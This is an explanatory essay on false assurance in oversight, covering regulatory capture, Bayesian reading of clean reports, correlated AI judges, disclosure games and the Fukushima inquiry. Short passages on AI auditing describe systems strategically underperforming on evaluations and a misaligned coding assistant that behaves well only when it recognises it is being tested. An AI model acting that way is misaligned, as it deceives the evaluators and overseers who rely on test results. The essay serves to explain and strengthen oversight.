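# The false sense of security from captured or misled oversight

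## What is a false sense of security in oversight?

Oversight means checking another party's conduct, usually on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves. Airline passengers rely on inspectors to examine the aircraft, and shareholders rely on auditors to verify the company's stock. A false sense of security arises when people trust such checks more than they should. This problem is familiar in aviation, banking and accountancy, and it now also concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of companies build systems that few outsiders can examine closely.

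An *overseer* is a person or body whose job is to check another's conduct, such as a regulator, auditor, inspector or evaluator. The *watched party* is the company, operator or AI system that the overseer checks. A *clean report* is an overseer's finding that it saw no serious problem, and *assurance* is any statement by an overseer that others rely on as a reason for confidence. *Control* is the ability to notice a serious problem in time and make the watched party stop or correct it. An overseer can give a lot of assurance while having very little control.

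Accountants use the word assurance more strictly. The Australian standard, reproduced in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), describes work in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion "designed to enhance the degree of confidence" of its intended users. Those users must include somebody other than the party responsible for the information. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), likewise requires the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users to be three separate parties. Assurance is therefore meant to give users confidence, but because they did not see the work, they can seldom tell whether that confidence is well founded.

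### From conduct to confidence

Suppose a chemical plant runs a boiler whose pressure must stay below 10 bar. Every hour, a worker copies the reading from a pressure gauge into a log. Once a month, a town inspector reads the log in the manager's office and writes to the council. Her May letter reports no problems. After the council publishes it, nearby families stop worrying and a councillor drops his proposal to hire a second inspector.

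In that town, the plant ran the boiler, a worker logged the gauge readings, and the inspector read the log and issued a report that reassured the public. She knew only the worker's figures and never examined the boiler herself. The families knew even less, because they had only her report. Detail is lost at each step, but confidence doesn't fall with it. It may well grow, because a report on official paper impresses people more than a worker's logbook does.

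The wording of her letter matters a good deal. ICAEW distinguishes assurance from "agreed-upon procedures", in which a practitioner carries out a list of steps and reports the facts without offering a conclusion. She would be reporting facts if she wrote "I read the 744 hourly entries for May and none reached 10 bar", but giving a conclusion if she wrote "The boiler is safe". She could write either letter after the same morning's work, and many readers in the town would treat them as equivalent.

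ICAEW calls the result *false assurance*, which it defines as "unjustified confidence that can mislead decision-makers". Fraud and malpractice can cause it, but so can complacency or misunderstanding. ICAEW's example is the common belief that the audit of a company's financial statements gives similar comfort about the rest of the annual report, on which the auditors need not give an opinion. A reader in the town makes the same mistake by taking a letter about boiler pressure as a verdict on the waste pond, which the inspector did not check. This can happen even though nobody at the plant has lied and the inspector has made no mistake.

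### Capture, dependence and deception

Suppose the boiler did run at 12 bar on four nights in May, but the inspector's letter still listed no problems. This could happen in more than one way.

The log may show the problem. The inspector sees that the entries for 2 a.m. read 12, but she accepts the manager's remark that the gauge sticks in cold weather. She has known him for ten years, hopes to work for him one day, and does not want to find the problem. This is *capture*, and it is called *regulatory capture* when an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Capture does not require a bribe, and scholars have offered several theories of how it comes about.

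Or perhaps the inspector is honest and keen, but the log contains no figure above 9 because the gauge sits on a side pipe, where the pressure is lower than in the boiler. The workers have copied every reading faithfully, and the manager believes the log as firmly as the inspector does. She cannot see the problem because she depends on evidence supplied by the plant, and none of it shows the problem.

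An overseer can also be misled by *deception*, which means that somebody shows her something false, as when the night foreman reads 12 and writes 9. Deception can also use true figures. A foreman who runs the boiler gently whenever the inspector's car is in the yard gives her accurate readings of an untypical day. With AI, the deceiver may be the system itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that more capable systems will be more likely to perform below their ability for strategic reasons. This is one reason they argue that outsiders will need more than a system's outputs to judge it.

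The distinction matters because captured and misled oversight need different remedies. The town can guard against capture by recruiting an inspector from elsewhere, paying her out of taxes and barring her from working for the plant for some years after she leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose similar measures for auditors of AI companies: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, and payment arrangements that make the auditor less dependent on the company. These measures would not fix the misplaced gauge, so even an incorruptible new inspector who read the same log would write the same letter.

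An inspector who depends on the plant's log needs direct access to the boiler. If she brings her own gauge and chooses where to fit it, she will find the high pressure whatever the log contains, provided that the boiler is running as usual. If the foreman lowers the pressure on inspection days, she also has to come unannounced or leave behind an instrument that the plant cannot tamper with. Better instruments will not help if the inspector would rather not read them.

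Brundage and colleagues build part of this into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the organisation. Only the highest level allows the auditor to rule out deception serious enough to change the findings. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice in AI at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. By their assessment, no audit of a leading AI company could rule out such deception at that time. They set out safeguards for the auditor's independence separately, which are needed because deep access achieves little if the auditor does not want to use it.

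These failures tend to occur together. An inspector who needs the manager's goodwill to get through the gate has a motive to believe what he says about the cold weather. A foreman who knows she reads only the log knows which figures to change. A captured inspector is also unlikely to ask for her own gauge.

Habit can have much the same effect without anyone intending it. *Auditing of AI* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from older kinds of audit, warns that safety auditing may turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security, which can make accidents more likely. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, describes financial audits that become "ceremonial" once the audited firm has built internal structures that steer the auditors along a set path. At the plant, this would mean that the manager keeps a desk free and a neat logbook ready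 for the inspector, whose checklist covers the log but not the boiler.

### Would the report have been different?

False security is different from having no oversight. If the town had no inspector, the families by the fence would know that nobody was checking. They might press for an alarm or keep a bag packed, and the councillor's proposal would still be under consideration. People who know they are uncertain can take precautions, but a clean report gives them a reason to stop. Whether the town would be better off without an inspector depends on what people would have done in her absence and on what she catches or deters.

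It is also different from honest oversight that was unlucky. An inspector might fit her own gauge in the right place and leave it running for most of the month, but miss the one night of high pressure because the battery failed. Her letter would be wrong, but the town would have had good grounds to believe it, since she would have caught most such nights. The inspector who reads the log of a sound boiler writes a true letter, but it gives the town no good grounds for confidence. So neither years without an accident nor a single accident is enough to show whether an overseer did the job well.

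A better test is whether the overseer would have reported differently if the problem had been there. The captured inspector would not, because she would have explained the entries away. Nor would the inspector who depends on the misplaced gauge, or the one whom the foreman deceives. In each case the letter would be the same whether the boiler runs at 9 bar or at 12, so it gives no information about the boiler, even if the inspector wrote it sincerely. The inspector with the failed battery would very probably have reported differently, so her clean letters deserve some belief. Most real overseers fall somewhere between these cases, and a reader can calculate how much a clean report from one of them should change their opinion.

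The question has to be asked about a specific problem. An inspector may be excellent at noticing high pressure but have no way to detect corrosion, so the same letter is good evidence about pressure and no evidence about corrosion. The council can ask the question before anything goes wrong, but people do not readily ask it even afterwards. The Independent, in an article on the spread of auditing, called the discipline "largely invulnerable to failure": when the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's business empire collapsed, few people questioned the role of audit itself.

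The question also covers only half of control, because an overseer must be able to act on what it finds. An inspector with a perfect gauge and no power to shut the boiler down will notice the danger but may be unable to do anything about it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* raises this problem for AI audits, since developers may ignore recommendations that threaten their business interests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a related problem as "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews an AI system's work but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to do it properly. It judges oversight by whether the institution still has a real capacity to slow, challenge and if necessary stop the system. This standard demands more than accurate reporting, so an overseer whose reports are accurate may still fail it.

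### Who oversees AI

Government regulators have legal powers over the parties they watch, though they do not always use those powers on the companies that build AI. Britain's stated policy has been to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators and laws such as those on data protection and equality. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave this position for the government in October 2025, when asked whether the country's AI testing institute would gain binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This approach mainly affects the bank or hospital that runs a model, and has much less effect on the developer that trained it.

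Government testing institutes examine AI models but do not license them. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The United States has a counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced in July the reorganisation that placed the British institute in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The institute's access to models has depended on developers' consent. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reported that no regulation required developers to share models before release, and that the institute's director thought they did so because they wanted to learn of any dangers. According to Westminster Brief, a questioner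 in Parliament pressed Kanishka Narayan, a minister for science and technology, on whether such voluntary commitments were enough.

The institute has declined to give assurances that AI systems are safe. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The public could still gain a false sense of security if a company announced that the institute had tested its model and people mistook the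 test for an approval. The testing is still useful without legal power. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

Nonprofit evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, test what AI models can do and review companies' arguments that their models are safe. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors work at METR or other organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in its case for more auditing, but they are also well placed to know how the present arrangements work.

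Companies' internal reviewers are employees who test their employer's models before release. They generally see far more than any outsider, but they work under what Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest, which includes pressure to narrow the scope of a review or sign it off early to meet a launch date. ICAEW's scheme allows assurance within a single organisation, as long as the managers who run the operation and the board that relies on the report are different people. An internal review can therefore give a company's directors real assurance, but the public is further removed from it. When the British government set up its institute in 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results.

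## How much should a clean report change one's mind?

A council that has just received the inspector's clean letter can work out how far to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, needs three numbers for this. The *prior* (p) is the chance of a serious hidden problem before the letter came. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of real problems of that kind that the overseer would notice. An inspector who sees the problem but explains it away counts here as having missed it. The *false alarm rate* (f) is the share of sound plants at which the overseer would report a problem anyway. After a clean report, the chance that the problem exists is:

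p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator covers plants with a problem that the overseer missed. The denominator adds the sound plants that also got a clean report. The table applies the formula to 1,000 plants, with a prior of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Out of 1,000 plants | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with a hidden problem | 100 | 100 |
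| Plants with a hidden problem and a clean report | 20 | 90 |
| Sound plants with a clean report | 855 | 855 |
| All plants with a clean report | 875 | 945 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean report | 2.3% | 9.5% |

A clean report from the overseer with the 80% detection rate cuts the chance of a problem from 10% to 2.3%, while one from the overseer with the 10% rate barely changes it. The two reports may be identical, so the council has to learn the detection rate another way, usually by deliberately testing the overseer. If the council thinks it is equally likely to have either overseer, it should put the chance of a problem at about 6% after a clean report.

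The weak inspector's record won't quickly reveal how weak she is. Of her 945 clean letters, 855 are correct, so a council reviewing them will find that she was right nine times out of ten. Nearly all of this success is due to most plants being sound. The prior matters for good inspectors too. If a plant is as likely as not to have a serious problem, a clean letter from the inspector with the 80% detection rate still leaves about a 17% chance that it has one.

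A clean report multiplies the odds of a problem by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the report gives no information. This would be true of an inspector who raises the alarm at 5% of sound plants and 5% of dangerous ones.

### Why several overseers may count as one

Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants have a problem, and a town inspector detects 60% of problems and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. She misses 40 of the 100 and sends clean letters to those 40 and the 900 sound plants, so a plant with a clean letter has about a 4.3% chance of having a problem. If the council then hires a county inspector who has the same detection rate but uses a separate gauge, that inspector finds 24 of the 40. This leaves 16 plants with problems among the 916 that have two clean letters, and the chance falls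 to about 1.7%.

If the county inspector only rereads the town inspector's figures, the same 40 plants get through again. The chance stays at 4.3%, even though the council now has two letters. In an intermediate case, a county inspector who fits a new gauge to the same badly placed side pipe might find one in five of the problems that the town inspector missed, which would leave about 3.4%. Having separate employers doesn't guarantee that the inspectors' letters are independent. They are independent only if, among plants that have the problem, one inspector's miss doesn't make the other's more likely.

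Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap among AI models. Developers use panels of language models to mark other models' work, in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Any answer that differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as an error. A formula from survey statistics then converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

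n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The errors of any two of the nine models on the panel had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models of the same sort would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't rise above 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

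Repeated tests by a single overseer can overlap just as badly. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through a deliberately naive argument that an AI coding assistant is safe. The argument starts with an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not want, and assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks. Such an assistant would have only about a 0.00004 chance of passing 1,000 tests, so 1,000 clean results reduce the probability of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. This result depends on the 1% rate staying fixed. If a misaligned assistant could recognise tests and behaved well in all of them, it would also pass all 1,000, and the probability of misalignment would still be one half.

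People who read several reports often miss the overlap between them, even when they have enough information to detect it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate a number from clues generated by four computers. In one round the clues were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four clues. Another group saw computer A's clue of 12, followed by the average of that clue with each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. The instructions explained how these messages were produced, and participants could recover the original clues with simple arithmetic. A participant who just averaged the messages would answer 9.88, because all four messages included the 12.

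Enke and Zimmermann measured double counting on a scale where 0 means correct use of the clues and 1 means full double counting. The median was 0.68 in the group with the shared source and 0.05 in the other group. Higher stakes made little difference. The mistake largely disappeared when participants had only two messages to combine, and most also answered correctly once they could compare both arrangements. This suggests that a council would judge reports better if somebody told it which ones rely on the same log.

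### When silence gives bad news away

The inspectors in these examples looked at something themselves, but an overseer often has only what the party it oversees chooses to show. Economists have worked out what a reader can learn from an informant who has a stake in the decision, and their first answer was surprisingly optimistic.

Suppose a laboratory grades every boiler in the county from 1 (weak) to 4 (strong), and each grade is equally common. Every plant gets a certificate, which it can withhold but not forge. The council knows this, and the higher it expects a boiler's grade to be, the longer it lets the plant run between inspections. If every plant withheld its certificate, the council would assume the average grade of 2.5, so a plant with a 4 does better by showing its certificate. The remaining plants then have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so a plant with a 3 shows its certificate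 too. Now the remaining plants average 1.5, and a plant with a 2 also gains by showing its certificate. Only plants with a 1 are left, so the council can infer their grade without seeing their certificates.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it happens even when a seller has no competitors. Vague but true statements don't help the seller. If a label promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer infers exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for "persuasion games", such as one between a regulated firm and its regulator. The reader in his model practises "extreme skepticism" and assumes that an informant withholds only unfavourable facts, so the informant can do no better than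 disclose everything.

If this held generally, an overseer could rely on suspicion alone and would need no gauge. But Milgrom's reader can check both the facts reported and the informant's claim to have left nothing out, and the second check would be hard for a town inspector. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of them drops the assumption that outsiders know the manager has information.

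In the certificate example, suppose half the plants in the county have never sent their boiler to the laboratory, and the council can't tell which. An untested plant has no certificate to show, so silence no longer implies a low grade. If the tested plants with grades 1 and 2 also keep quiet, two-thirds of the silent plants are untested and average 2.5, while the other third average 1.5. The council should therefore expect a grade of about 2.2 from a silent plant. That is higher than 2 but lower than 3, so plants with a 2 are right to stay quiet, plants with a 3 still show their certificates, and the unravelling stops halfway. The council's estimate is correct on average, but the council can't tell a weak boiler from an untested one.

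Too much information can have a similar effect. Milgrom also found that when a reader can absorb only a limited number of items, the informant will show her the most favourable ones. If a manager has 744 hourly readings and an inspector has time for only 20, the manager will show her the 20 lowest. A shrewd inspector can infer that the other 724 are at least as high as the highest she saw, but they could be almost any amount higher.

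Real readers are less suspicious than those in the models. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' expectations of the receivers were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. An overseer may wait years for such feedback, because a weak boiler can run for a long time before it bursts.

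AI developers have the same choice about what to show. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) is about markets for AI systems, where suppliers can advertise favourable test results and say little about limitations. It points in particular to voluntary "model cards", in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. Developers can choose what to include, and can profit from leaving things out where no enforceable rule prevents it.

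### Claims that nobody can check

Certificates that nobody can forge are rare. More often, a manager just tells the inspector that the plant is in good order. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled statements that the reader cannot verify, which economists call *cheap talk* because the informant faces no penalty for lying. They found that the informant reveals only the broad category the facts fall into, and that the reader can learn more when their interests are closer.

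For example, suppose the danger at a plant is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The inspector wants precautions to match the danger, but the manager wants them 10 points lower because they cost money. If the inspector believed the manager's exact figures, he would understate the danger by 10. Once she learned to add 10 back, he would understate it by more, and soon she could learn nothing from his figures.

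He can still tell her credibly whether the danger is above or below 70. She then sets precautions at the middle of the range he reports, which is 85 or 35. When the danger is 80, he wants precautions of 70, so he voluntarily reports high danger because 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is. When the danger is 60, he wants 50 and reports low danger. His reassurance is much vaguer than his warning because "below 70" covers most of the scale. If he wanted precautions 25 or more points below the danger, she could learn nothing from what he said. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an informant can tell her everything if he shares her interests, but nothing useful if his interests are directly opposed to hers.

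### Conditions that an overseer can create

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places verifiable disclosure and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum. An overseer can move its informants away from cheap talk by penalising lies. To deter a lie, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain. If a false log saves the plant £100,000 and the chance of detection is one in twenty, a fine of less than £2 million will not deter a manager who thinks only of money. An overseer therefore needs a decent detection rate even if its penalties are heavy.

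A ban on lying still permits silence. Grossman's result implies that a duty to disclose adds nothing where lying is impossible, checking is free and readers draw the right conclusion from silence. The duty can help when those assumptions fail, but how much depends on the details of the rule. In the county with untested boilers, an order to show any existing certificate is easy to evade, because a plant can claim to have none. The council would do better to make every plant test its boiler and have the laboratory send the results straight to the town hall. A plant could then no longer explain its silence by saying it had never tested, and a council too trusting to infer a bad result from silence would see the result anyway.

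The council can also listen to somebody who wants the bad news to come out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition between informants brings out all the relevant facts, assuming the reader can verify what they tell her. They found that one interested party may be enough if the reader is shrewd and understands both the subject and that party's motives. If she lacks this knowledge, adding informants is generally not enough, but informants with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for much of what she doesn't know. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known. Two managers who would both lose their bonuses over a bad report don't meet this condition, but a workers' safety representative may, unless she fears that a bad report would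 close the plant.

The order of the hearing may matter too. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) examines informants who must use resources to misreport, such as a manager who takes staff off production to fabricate data. It recommends consulting parties with opposed interests publicly and in sequence, which it finds efficient and robust to collusion. The council would hear the manager at an open meeting and then ask the safety representative to reply. Her reply would add information only if she had her own access to the boiler.

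## Why do regulators come to serve those they regulate?

An inspector may have good information and still not act on it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have offered several explanations of why regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. Only some of these assume dishonest officials. Each predicts a different pattern of failure and calls for a different remedy.

### Money, jobs and threats

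The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a new safety rule would cost each of ten plants £1 million and be worth £200 to each of 100,000 residents. The residents would gain £20 million in total, twice what the plants would lose. But a manager with £1 million at stake will hire a lawyer and attend every hearing, while a resident with £200 at stake will hardly read the notice. Officials therefore hear mostly from the plants, which can also help politicians with money and votes. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

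This account predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will beat large groups with little at stake, and that established firms will seek rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's examples included the weight limits that American states set for lorries, which competed with the railways. The account also predicts exceptions, such as when an insurer has to pay for every burst boiler and so has as much reason as the plants to attend the hearings.

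Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models supervision as a hierarchy with three levels: a principal who wants a job done well, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sometimes obtains proof of how the agent is doing. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it. In the boiler town, the council is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the inspector is the supervisor.

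Suppose the inspector finds a fault that would cost the plant £100,000 to repair. On a fixed salary she gains nothing by reporting it, and the manager would pay up to £100,000 for her silence. If the council offers her a bonus above £100,000 for each documented fault, the manager can't profitably outbid it. A smaller bonus will do if the manager's favour is worth less to her than it costs the plant. A promised job that costs the plant £100,000 may be worth only £60,000 to her, since the secret may come out or the job may never materialise. Any bonus above £60,000 is then enough.

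The council should therefore reward evidence of faults, not quiet months or the number of visits. It can also reduce the manager's stake in hiding faults by paying half the repair bill. He then has only £50,000 at stake, and a bonus just above £30,000 is enough to outbid him. The model predicts more concealment where the stakes are high and the supervisor gets little for reporting faults. Its assumption that nobody can forge evidence is important, because an inspector who earns £60,000 per fault has a motive to report faults in sound boilers.

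Favours often take the form of jobs. The *revolving door* is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. If hopes of a job make officials lenient, the leniency should appear before they leave and favour the firms that later hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found this pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an official can also impress employers by mastering the rules and enforcing them strictly, so taking an industry job doesn't by itself show that she was lenient.

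Firms can use threats too. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. An investigator who looked only for payments would miss this kind of influence.

### Too much paper, and too much in common

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how even honest officials can come to serve the firms they regulate. American agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. Firms therefore have good reason to submit everything they have. Staff spend their time answering the submissions, while groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out. The agency ends up hearing mainly from the firms, even if everything they submit is accurate.

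*Information capture* in this sense should be worst where rules are highly technical and no well-funded opponent reads the industry's filings. Regulators may also depend on the industry because it holds knowledge they lack. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to capture because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for advice. Higher pay for officials would help only if it helped the agency build its own expertise.

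James Kwak, in a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, describes *cultural capture*, in which regulators absorb an industry's views because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them or move in the same circles. These regulators sincerely believe that what suits the industry also suits the public. Kwak's main example is finance, where critics have long worried about bank examiners' deference. The inspector who accepted the manager's story about the cold weather might have done so because they trained together and she respects him as an engineer.

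Cultural capture should have the most effect where the evidence leaves room for judgement. A friend's opinion is unlikely to change how a regulator reads a pressure gauge, but it can easily decide whether the regulator considers the gauge reliable. Banning regulators from later working for the companies they regulate does little to prevent this kind of influence. Kwak's suggestions include recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing a "devil's advocate" inside the agency.

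### What the Fukushima commission found

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine, and gave it the power to demand documents. The commission interviewed 1,167 people over more than 900 hours and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in July 2012.

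The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. New earthquake guidelines had also required reinforcement work, but NISA tacitly accepted long delays. By the day of the earthquake, none of the required work had been done on the three reactors that melted down.

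A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power. It told the operators they did not need to, because such a loss was unlikely and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write a report explaining why the precaution was unnecessary. The Diet's investigators had to use their legal powers to get the evidence for this, after NISA failed to answer several requests.

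According to the commission, TEPCO resisted new rules through the industry's federation and drew out negotiations because the rules might have interrupted the running of the plants and helped opponents who were suing the operators. The regulators had reason to go along, since they had assured the public that nuclear power was safe and a stricter rule would have suggested that the existing plants were not. NISA was also part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The commission described the regulators as captives of an industry that knew far more than they did.

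These conclusions came from one of four main inquiries. *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares the four, found that the people who set up each inquiry expected the others to be biased, and that this mistrust affected their choice of members and methods. The Diet commission's harsh language about TEPCO therefore deserves less weight than the documents whose release it forced. A later inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) still drew on the Diet commission's criticism of TEPCO's management and influence over regulators.

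### When is a claim of capture proved?

People often allege capture on much thinner evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Olney was describing the public's false sense of security as useful to the railways, and scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

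In their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter think that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler held that a regulation's intended effects should be deduced from its actual ones. But almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some and can then accuse them of having arranged it. The chapter discusses a supposedly classic case from 1927, when American regulators refused to widen the band of frequencies for radio broadcasting. Later writers said that established stations had wanted to keep out rivals. A re-examination found no evidence of improper pressure, and listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too.

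Heavy reliance on an industry's information doesn't prove that a regulator has been captured. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that when a subject is very complex, even a regulator who serves the public faithfully may need the industry's knowledge and make decisions that favour the industry. The public may be better off with such regulation than with a ban or no regulation.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

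- state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Fukushima easily meets the first requirement, since few people would dispute that a nuclear regulator should guard against a known route to a meltdown. The second is harder to meet, because a rule that never existed can't be changed. But Carpenter and Moss also recognise *corrosive capture*, in which firms make regulation or its enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. The delayed reinforcement work and the missing instructions on tsunamis fit that description.

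The evidence that the industry intended to weaken regulation is strong for some failures and weak for others. The operators lobbied against new rules, had clear motives and wrote the justification for leaving out a precaution. But the state also wanted to promote nuclear power, and might have been lenient without any lobbying. The commission also found that NISA had failed to tell TEPCO about precautions that the United States had ordered for its own plants after the attacks of September 2001. It thought that these might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. TEPCO can hardly have arranged for NISA not to tell it about them. Capture probably explains much of the regulatory failure at Fukushima, but not all of it.

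Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. It is *weak* if the regulation still does the public more good than having none, and *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new policy and agency. Suppose a town's boiler inspections prevent £10 million of damage a year and cost £4 million. If capture wastes £3 million of the benefit, the town is still £3 million better off, so the capture is weak. If it wastes £8 million, the town loses £2 million and the capture is strong. A full calculation would also include the precautions residents drop because they trust the inspections. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare.

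It is difficult to argue that Japan would have been safer running the same reactors with no regulator at all. A more realistic comparison is between the existing regulator, NISA, and a replacement. In 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created a new authority outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, as one would expect if the capture had been strong. The decision shows that the government believed a new regulator would do better, but proving it right would require comparing how the two agencies performed.

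Critics think Carpenter and Moss set too high a standard for proving capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes their admission that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Even for their best candidate, the American board that once controlled which airlines could fly which routes, there is too little proof of the industry's intent. The Regulatory Review reports law professor Sidney Shapiro's view that an agency which frequently adopts rules favouring the regulated firms "raises at least an inference of capture". Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but think overdiagnosis is more common.

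How much proof of intent one needs depends on the decision. A court or parliament deciding whom to blame should ask about intent, and so should a council choosing between banning job offers to inspectors and training them better. A family deciding whether to believe the inspector's letter has less need to ask, because a low detection rate makes the letter weak evidence whatever the reason for the low rate.

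### Evidence from AI policy

Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy, one through interviews and the other through news reports. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, a few of them European. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

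| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside industry as out of date |
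| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored content |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding sympathetic election candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Submitting many comments on a draft government framework |

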